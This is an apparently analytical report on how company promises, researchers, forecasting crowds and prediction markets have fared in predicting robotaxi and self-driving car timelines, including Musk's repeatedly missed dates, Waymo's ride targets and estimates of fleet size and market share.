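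In other cases, the company launched something on time but changed what the promise meant. Waymo opened its paid service in December 2018, as promised, but with safety drivers and only for people who had already joined its trial. Tesla started charging for rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in every car. Even after Tesla began removing these employees, only a limited number of cars ran without one, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Nissan's highway system let drivers take their hands off the wheel but required them to watch the road, which is driver assistance rather than self-driving.

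General Motors delivered the robotaxi service it had promised, but the service did not last. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and had expanded to other cities by the following summer. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Why the average delay misleads

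Five of the eleven claims came true at least in part. Tesla's Austin service was about seven months late, Urmson's claim about 1.1 years, Waymo's public service 1.8 years, General Motors' launch 2.4 years and Brin's claim 3 years. The average delay for these five was 1.8 years, but adding two years to any company's date would ignore the other six claims.

That rule would ignore the six claims that have not come true. They are four to nine years overdue, and some will never come true because the company gave up. Even if all six came true tomorrow, the average delay for all eleven claims would be 3.9 years, more than twice as long, so the true average must be longer. The median is safer because it does not depend on when, or whether, the most overdue claims come true. Six of the eleven claims are at least four years late, so the median delay is at least four years.

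These eleven famous claims are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember bold promises that failed than modest ones that succeeded. Four years is therefore probably too pessimistic for an ordinary product announcement.

### Musk's yearly forecasts

Musk has given a new date almost every year. According to CarAdvice's *Elon Musk*, in late 2014 he expected cars far safer than human drivers to be ready for the market by 2020, as did many carmakers. By October 2015 his estimate was about three years, and that December he cut it to two in an interview with Korosec (*Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, 2015). According to Electrek (2015), he meant a car that could handle every safety-critical task for an entire trip. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the two-year estimate in June 2016.

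| Year | What Musk expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Highly autonomous cars, far safer than human drivers | 2020 |
| 2015 | Complete autonomy | Late 2017 |
| 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles can summon a car from New York | Early 2018 |
| 2017 | People can sleep in the car | 2019 |
| 2018 | Full self-driving | 2019 |
| 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 |
| 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5, which means driving anywhere | 2020 |
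| 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a person | 2021 |
| 2022 | Full self-driving that is safer than a person | 2022 |
| 2023 | Full autonomy, perhaps | 2023 |
| 2024 | Unsupervised driving by private cars in Texas and California | 2025 |
| 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 |
| 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth | 2027 |

Tesla has missed every date that has passed. The 2014 forecast looked furthest ahead and came closest, but only because Waymo opened its driverless service in the year it predicted.

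In his October 2015 talk, Musk suggested measuring progress in AI by whether one's predictions were moving closer or further away. His own predicted date moved from 2020 to 2017 in about a year, so by that test progress was accelerating rapidly. Since 2018 he has nearly always predicted the same year or the next, so the date has receded by about a year every year.

Tesla's software improved over this period, as the owners' logs show. But an unsupervised car needs a far lower failure rate than those logs record, and Musk seems to have set his dates on the assumption that the remaining improvement would be quick.

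In a January 2016 tweet quoted by Fortune (2016), Musk wrote that the feature for summoning a car should work anywhere connected by land and not blocked by borders. That October he said a Tesla would demonstrate a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching it, even to charge it. In January 2026, eight years after that deadline, Alex Roy and his team rode a Tesla from the Los Angeles area to New York and reported no disengagements. They used the supervised system, which required a driver to watch the road the whole way.

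Tesla also told buyers in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that the company had passed over a popular question about upgrading cars with an older computer. A launch on newer cars might therefore not fulfil the promise to early buyers.

### The 10-billion-mile requirement

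Musk has sometimes given a mileage instead of a date. In his 2016 "master plan" for Tesla, he expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving cars. In January 2026 he wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data.

Tesla's owners had driven more than 10 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by May 4, 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). They drove about 14 million miles a day with the system at the start of the year and about 29 million by late April. Privately owned Teslas still needed supervision after the total passed 14 billion miles.

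A mileage total is a weak test of how well the cars drive. In June, a month after Tesla reached 10 billion miles, the owners' tracker showed a critical disengagement every 1,950 miles. If that rate had applied to all 10 billion miles, drivers would have taken over about 5 million times because they thought safety required it. More data can help engineers find rare failures, but the number of miles needed depends on how the engineers use the data, and nobody outside Tesla can check how Musk arrived at 10 billion.

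### Why companies promise early

Investors pay for expected growth, so an early date can be worth money before a company has built anything. General Motors gave its 2019 date at an investor event in November 2017, and six months later the SoftBank Vision Fund agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise. In *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Tesla's shares trade at about 196 times the earnings analysts expect for 2027 and argues that the price already assumes Musk's timetable. Tesla had a second reason to promise early dates, because it was selling owners a self-driving package years before the cars could drive themselves.

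Companies also felt pressure to match their rivals' dates. In December 2015, IBTimes UK reported that Google, Apple and other companies were aiming for 2020. A carmaker that announced 2030 would have seemed behind to investors and to the few engineers who could do the work. This pressure probably explains why so many dates fell between 2019 and 2021, although companies may also have copied one another's honest guesses.

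A defender of the companies could argue that these statements were marketing and that the engineers privately had more realistic forecasts. There is some evidence for this at Tesla. According to a 2021 California DMV memo, a Tesla engineer told officials that Musk's prediction of Level 5 that year did not match engineering reality.

Uber's records suggest the opposite, that its private forecasts were no more cautious than its public ones. Documents from Waymo's lawsuit against the company, unsealed in 2019, show that in 2016 Uber was planning for 75,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022. Those plans were much more ambitious than the Volvo deal it later announced. Two companies are too few to show how common either pattern is, but Uber's case is a reason not to assume that insiders know when robotaxis will be ready.

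### Promises that companies kept

Musk said in October 2024 that Tesla would start making the Cybercab before 2027 and sell it for less than $30,000. Production began in 2026, and the car started carrying paying passengers in Austin that September. Tesla opened invitation-only orders in November at $29,990, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). That is within the promised price, but buyers will also pay about $300 a month for the driving software.

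Waymo has a good recent record of meeting its dates for individual cities. In February 2026 it said it would open in San Diego and Denver later that year, and Compton reported in September that it had opened in both. Aurora came close to meeting its date for driverless trucks. It had planned to launch them by the end of 2024 and announced the launch in April 2025, though the trucks apparently still carried an observer a year later.

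These promises were made months or a couple of years ahead, and most depended on work that a company can schedule, such as building a production line or preparing another city for software that already works. Musk's missed dates depended on reaching a very low failure rate, which no company has shown it can schedule.

### Waymo's target of a million rides a week

Waymo's best-known current promise became firmer as the company repeated it. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, first said to expect the company to be "offering one million trips per week" by the end of 2026, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In December 2025, Waymo wrote in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it was "on a path" to that number. By February 2026, Mawakana was predicting more than a million paid rides a week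 in the United States alone, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

Waymo was then giving about 400,000 rides a week. By mid-November it was giving more than half a million, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). It would have to double that in six weeks to reach a million on time, so it will almost certainly miss. If rides kept growing at the rate of those nine months, they would reach a million a week in early 2029. If they doubled within a year, as they did before, they would get there in late 2027.

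Fleet size accounts for much of the gap. Half a million weekly rides from 4,000 cars is 125 rides per car, and at that rate a million rides would take 8,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wanted that many by the end of 2026. But a shortage of cars can't be the whole explanation, because weekly rides in California in September were only about 8 percent above their April peak, even though Hubbard found that the fleet there had kept growing.

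Waymo's software has also held the company back, because it works on most roads but fails on some. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5 three of its cars drove into a closed work area on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic. The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

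Waymo's plan for more than 20 additional cities in 2026 is harder to judge because the company and the press have described it differently. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, describes it as expansion into those cities, while Claims Journal describes a mix of testing and commercial launches. In its December post, Waymo described only early groundwork for them. In October Waymo was serving 15 American cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February. It has not opened 20 new services, but it may well have done groundwork in 20 places.

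Waymo's next reported goal is 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same number as the Jaguar order of 2018. At 125 rides per car per week, that fleet would provide about 2.5 million rides a week. The goal comes from people familiar with Waymo's plans rather than a public announcement, so if companies' private plans are more realistic than their public promises, it should be easier to meet. The fleet would still have to grow fivefold in 14 months.

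### Tesla's promise of unsupervised private cars

On October 21, 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he was referring to cars that owners add to the fleet Tesla manages. These cars would drive themselves only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate, which in most cities is a small area with mainly slow roads. For example, an owner in Miami might be able to send her car out to earn fares in the west of the city, but it could not drive her to Orlando unsupervised.

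Six weeks later, on December 3, Musk told shareholders he was 99 percent confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Elluswamy's forecast could come true on time while Musk's was still far from met. Musk's forecast also depends on regulators in every country, and even Tesla's supervised system had approval in only nine European Union countries by the autumn.

At the same meeting, Musk explained why Tesla would sell only a few Cybercabs in December. Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars by driving them remotely, and the company has not finished the software that would let owners do the same. Musk said it would be dangerous to give that ability to everyone on the internet. So even if Tesla meets its date, its plans for cars without a supervising driver still include someone who can drive them remotely.

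## Forecasts by researchers, crowds and markets

Researchers, online crowds, banks and consultants, most of whom don't sell self-driving cars, have also forecast the technology's progress. They have predicted what the cars will be able to do, when driverless services will open, how many cities will have one, what share of rides robotaxis will win and how large the fleets will grow. Most of these forecasts set no limit on remote assistance. The main exceptions are forecasts about Level 5, at which a car can drive itself anywhere.

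### Ten cities by July 2023

Paul Christiano (2023), an AI researcher, wrote in July 2023 that he had just lost about a dozen bets. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, and he repeated the bet because almost everyone he met disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, 50 to 60 percent in mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018. The first service that might have met the terms was Waymo's in Phoenix, in 2022.

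He had reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology can't yet do. But he had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and the three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50 percent was crazy. In hindsight he would have said 30 to 40 percent, because experts know about obstacles they can't easily explain and the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than it looks from outside.

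He expected to gain 20 cents for every dollar he staked, based on a 60 percent chance of winning, but with a 30 to 40 percent chance he should have expected to lose 20 to 40 cents. He still thinks an estimate of 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, because by 2023 the technology and the rules were mature enough for deployment and the pandemic had set ride-hailing back.

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Because the event did not happen, Christiano's 60 percent scores 0.36, while a sceptic's 10 percent would have scored 0.01. That favours the sceptics, but all his bets depended on the same event, so a dozen losses should count as a single piece of evidence.

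When a reader asked for a new forecast, Christiano gave a median of 2.5 years, or January 2026, until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities. He had first posted two years but raised it within a minute, and he told readers to consider that change when judging how stable the estimate was.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, when it started carrying passengers in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026). This was within a month of his median forecast but did not quite meet his terms. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities by population, although its metropolitan area is well within the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Waymo also limited the service in all four places to people it had invited.

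Waymo later let anyone in Dallas hail a car, and Waymo (2026) announced the same for Houston on August 20. San Diego and Denver followed in September. With the five cities it served at the end of 2025, Waymo was then open in nine of the 50 largest cities. If Tesla's driverless robotaxis in Fort Worth and Miami count, the total passed ten by November 2. Waymo alone would have reached ten sooner if it had stopped requiring invitations in Miami or San Antonio by September. On a strict reading, the median forecast, which came from the comments under a blog post, was therefore only seven to nine months too early.

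Some of the original bets had a harder condition, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Christiano defined coverage as the share of days on which the weather lets the cars run, multiplied by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. A service that runs on 95 percent of days and covers half the endpoints would score 47.5 percent and narrowly fail. His median forecast for ten such cities was January 2027. That now looks too early, because Waymo entered many of its cities only in 2026. The consulting firm BCG estimates that a robotaxi service needs at least three years to cover a third of its target area in a typical American city.

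### Predictions of what would not happen early

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. Most give a year before which something will not happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but been slightly too optimistic overall.

| Prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | Situation in late 2026 |
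|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in part of Phoenix in October 2020, with remote assistance |
| The same in ten major cities, using cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo serves 15 cities, but with dedicated cars |
| Such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 |
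| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major city | 2032 | Waymo offers nearly this in San Francisco, with remote assistance |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Not yet |

The fourth prediction would have been wrong by eight years if Brooks had accepted Waymo's San Francisco service as driverless. He classed the service as "hemming and hawing", his term for feats that seem to happen without human intervention but rely on people whose role the companies don't disclose. He had applied the same reasoning to Cruise after it disclosed in 2023 that it used remote assistance.

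The category is useful because it distinguishes cars with an empty driver's seat from cars that need no human help. But Brooks does not say how little help would be acceptable. As long as companies keep their rates of remote assistance secret, he can defend a prediction by pointing out that some assistance exists. A "no earlier than" prediction is also hard to get wrong, since it comes true even if the event never happens. His record is good evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 expected too much too soon, but it is little help in predicting when anything will arrive.

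He was too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was not on a path to a real service and was years from deploying a car without a steering wheel, but the Cybercab was carrying paying passengers in Austin that September.

In 2025 Brooks also predicted that, over the following ten years, Waymo and Zoox would decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. Brooks expected the human intervention rate to be the key measure because it would determine profitability. A taxi driver deals with problems on the spot, but a robotaxi company has to pay remote staff and field workers to do so. Brooks gives the example of Waymo using an app called Honk to pay people about $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

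Waymo has 70 remote agents on duty around the clock, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, remote help would cost roughly 88 cents for each of 400,000 weekly rides. BCG puts robotaxi operating costs above $8 per kilometre in some markets and expects about 80 cents in the United States by 2035. At those rates, a 4.25-mile ride would cost about $55 and $5.50 respectively, so remote help would make up less than 2 percent of the higher cost but 16 percent of the lower one. If one ride in 20 also needed a $20 field visit, the average cost per ride would rise by another dollar.

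So Brooks's claim fits a mature service better than today's, where the rest of the operation is so expensive that the cost of remote help hardly matters. These calculations also suggest that a company could afford field visits on 5 percent of rides if most visits were as simple as closing a door, though towing a car costs far more.

### Crowds on driverless services

Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, asked in November 2017 whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd's estimate started at about 75 percent and fell to 15 percent early in 2018. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018) report in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* that the organisers resolved the question as "yes" in March. A forecast of 15 percent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.72, which is worse than the 0.25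 for a forecast of 50 percent.

Yet the crowd was right in the ordinary sense of the words, because Waymo's driverless service for the general public was still more than two years away. The sceptics lost because the terms accepted a service for members of Waymo's early-rider programme and allowed an employee in the car, as long as that person was not in the driver's seat.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic early on in six of the eight questions about self-driving cars. In January 2018, forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that California would receive fewer than ten reports of crashes involving self-driving cars in the first half of the year, but it received 26.

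The terms of a bet mattered again when Tesla launched its Austin service in June 2025. On Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, the odds of a launch fell on the day Tesla's cars began carrying passengers. The terms required a service open to all Austin residents, and Tesla had admitted only invited riders. Fortune (2025) reported that bettors gave less than a one-in-three chance of a qualifying launch in July. Neither the access requirement nor the launch itself depended on how often Tesla's employees stepped in.

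Recent forecasts of the number of cities with robotaxi service have been too cautious. In May 2025, Good Judgment's public website asked how many American metropolitan areas Waymo would serve with paid rides and no backup drivers at the end of 2025 and of 2027. When the first question closed, the crowd gave the correct answer, "6 or 7", a probability of 83 percent (Good Judgment Open, 2025). Forecasters could update their answers until the last day, which makes this result less impressive.

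The longer-range forecast is a better test. In Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One, the commercial ride-hailing* (2025), the crowd's most likely range for the end of 2027 was 14 to 17 areas, with a 33 percent chance. It gave a combined 42 percent chance to fewer than 14. Waymo was serving 15 cities by October 2026. Some of them may share a metropolitan area, but San Jose and San Francisco count separately under the question's rules, so Waymo has probably reached the most likely range more than a year early.

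Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted when self-driving taxis will be available to people like themselves. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date after December 2028 (Metaculus, 2020). By late October 2025 the median for any company's service had moved to October 2026. Waymo had been open to the public in Phoenix for five years by then, so users must have been predicting something broader than a service in one city.

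Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024) concerns access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. In late 2025, Metaculus listed medians of October 2028 for 5 percent of Americans, December 2030 for 10 percent and May 2034 for 20 percent. Only 12 people had made a forecast, too few to treat the medians as a crowd's judgment. Five percent is about 17 million people, roughly the combined population of the Los Angeles and San Francisco metropolitan areas. If living inside a service area counts as access, Waymo may already be close to the 5 percent mark.

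### Forecasts of what the cars can do

Metaculus user zavaindar (2015) posted the earliest of these capability questions, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, on the last day of 2015. Forecasters gave it a 35 percent chance, and it resolved as "no" in January 2018, for a Brier score of 0.12. The crowd was right to doubt Musk, who had just promised complete autonomy within two years, but its forecast was still too high.

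Metaculus now dates the arrival of commercially available Level 4 cars to October 2020, the month Waymo opened in Phoenix. The median forecast for Level 5 in late 2025 was August 2029. Forecasters therefore expected Level 5 to arrive about nine years after a company could run driverless cars in a place it had chosen.

*Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has unusually demanding terms. A car must be able to go from any parking spot in the United States to any other without human intervention, through construction and in any weather a person could drive in, and do the equivalent in most of Europe. It may need a human to buy a ferry ticket but must board the ferry by itself. A robotaxi service limited to selected cities does not count.

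| Available by | Market's probability, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% |
| 2027 | 9% |
| 2028 | 16% |
| 2029 | 23% |
| 2030 | 45% |
| 2032 | 69% |
| 2034 | 86% |

By these odds, Level 5 has about an even chance of arriving by 2030 or 2031. The market has had only 74 traders, and its prices have sometimes been inconsistent. According to one commenter, it once gave Level 5 an 83 percent chance of arriving by 2034 but only a 66 percent chance by 2036, though the chance cannot be lower for the later date. By March 2026 the 2034 figure had barely changed, while the 2036 figure had risen to 90 percent. Most of that rise came from traders correcting the inconsistency rather than reacting to news about cars.

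The programmers Jeff Atwood and John Carmack have a $10,000 charity bet on a similar question. In codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood bets that Level 5 cars will not be commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030. Manifold's odds favour Atwood by about three to one, but his bet requires the cars only in major cities, which should help Carmack.

The general public once gave a similar date for a more ambitious outcome. Bazilinskyy's *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?* reports on 15 surveys of 18,970 people in 128 countries between 2014 and 2019. The median respondent expected most cars in their country to drive fully automatically by 2030. People surveyed later were less likely to expect this soon.

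In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of experts on autonomous vehicles, timelines in general had also slipped by one to two years since 2023. Respondents expected robotaxis to spread on a large scale worldwide in 2030. For private cars, the largest group, 49 percent, expected the mass market to be for advanced driver assistance.

### Market share and fleet size

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It told them that Level 4 vehicles provided 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and asked what the percentage would be in 2027 and 2030. For 2030, the median forecast was 20 percent among experts, 8 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among members of the public.

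The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his method to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed the share would double every year. Three doublings of 0.27 percent give 2.2 percent for 2027, and six give 17.3 percent for 2030. He then considered how he might be wrong. Growth would be faster if regulators were lenient and Musk managed to turn existing Teslas into robotaxis all at once, and slower if an accident provoked a backlash. One year without growth would halve his figure for 2030, to roughly what the median superforecaster expected.

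Goldman Sachs expects about 35,000 robotaxis to be operating in the United States in 2030 and to have 8 percent of the rideshare market. Wells Fargo's analysts expect Waymo alone to have 3.5 percent by 2027 and 10 percent by 2030, according to *Google’s Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030*.

The last column below converts these shares into numbers of cars. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024. If that was 0.27 percent of the market, Americans were taking about 56 million ride-hailing trips a week. The conversion assumes that the market stays that size and that each car gives 125 rides a week, Waymo's recent average.

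| Forecaster | Share in 2027 | Share in 2030 | Robotaxis needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | 89,000 |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | 77,000 |
| Median member of the public | – | 12% | 53,000 |
| Wells Fargo (Waymo only) | 3.5% | 10% | 44,000 |
| Median superforecaster | – | 8% | 36,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | – | 8% | 36,000 |

Goldman Sachs's fleet estimate nearly matches the number in the last row, so its two forecasts are consistent. Waymo's half a million weekly rides in November 2026 are about 0.9 percent of the market, slightly behind Mayland's doubling path. If Waymo reaches its reported goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and grows steadily until then, it will average about 1.2 million rides a week that year, or 2.2 percent of the market, as Mayland forecast. The experts' 7.3 percent would require about four million rides a week, which now looks unattainable.

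The consulting firm BCG expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis worldwide by 2035. Its base scenario includes about 350,000 in the United States and 850,000 in China. BCG thinks growth will be gradual because entering an American city takes up to two years and costs $15 million to $30 million, and operators then add only 250 to 300 cars a year. Waymo has grown faster in its biggest markets. Estimates of its San Francisco fleet rose from 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 about a year later.

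S&P Global Mobility forecasts that annual sales of Level 4 vehicles for mobility services will rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to roughly 500,000 in 2035, still less than 1 percent of light-vehicle sales. If sales grew at a constant rate, companies would buy about 1.5 million such vehicles over the decade. Even after old cars retire, the resulting fleet would be well within BCG's range. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035, mostly in China and the United States.

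### How far these forecasts can stand in for the 95 percent threshold

No forecaster appears to have published a date or a probability for robotaxis completing 95 percent of trips without human help. The research group RethinkX made a well-known prediction that self-driving cars would account for 95 percent of all car miles by 2030, according to Automotive Fleet, but that is about how many people will give up driving. The prediction will almost certainly prove wrong, because Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year and Waymo has driven only about 300 million since it began.

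The other forecasts can stand in for the threshold only to the extent that they limit human help.

| What the forecast predicts | Example | Human help it allows | What it implies about trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Manifold's Level 5 market | None while driving | Nearly all trips need no help, anywhere |
| Driverless service | Kapoor and colleagues' Waymo question | Any remote help, and an employee outside the driver's seat | Nobody drives from the driver's seat |
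| Number of cities | Christiano's forecast of 2023 | Any remote help or field retrieval | Very little |
| Market share | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Whatever Level 4 allows | Field retrievals are rare enough to afford |
| Fleet size | BCG's range for 2035 | Unspecified | The same, if the fleets make money |

A Level 5 forecast gives a latest date for the strictest version of the threshold, in which robotaxis complete trips without any help. A car that can cross two continents unaided could certainly complete 95 percent of short city trips, but a robotaxi that stays inside a favourable operating domain might do so years earlier. Manifold's median of 2030 or 2031, which comes from a small group of traders, is therefore a cautious proxy for when the strictest version will be met.

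The 35,000 robotaxis in Goldman Sachs's forecast would provide about 4.4 million rides a week. If 5 percent of those rides needed a technician, the companies would have to make about 219,000 field visits a week, so the bank must be assuming that far more than 95 percent of rides will finish without a field visit. The forecast doesn't indicate how often the cars would need remote advice.

Few forecasters distinguish between remote assistance and remote driving, the two main kinds of remote help. A Manifold market on whether Tesla would catch up with Waymo allows remote assistance but not remote driving, a rule that would exclude some of Tesla's trips. Brooks comes closest to forecasting the threshold, because he says the intervention rate is the number that matters, but he doesn't say what rate would be low enough or when a company will reach it.
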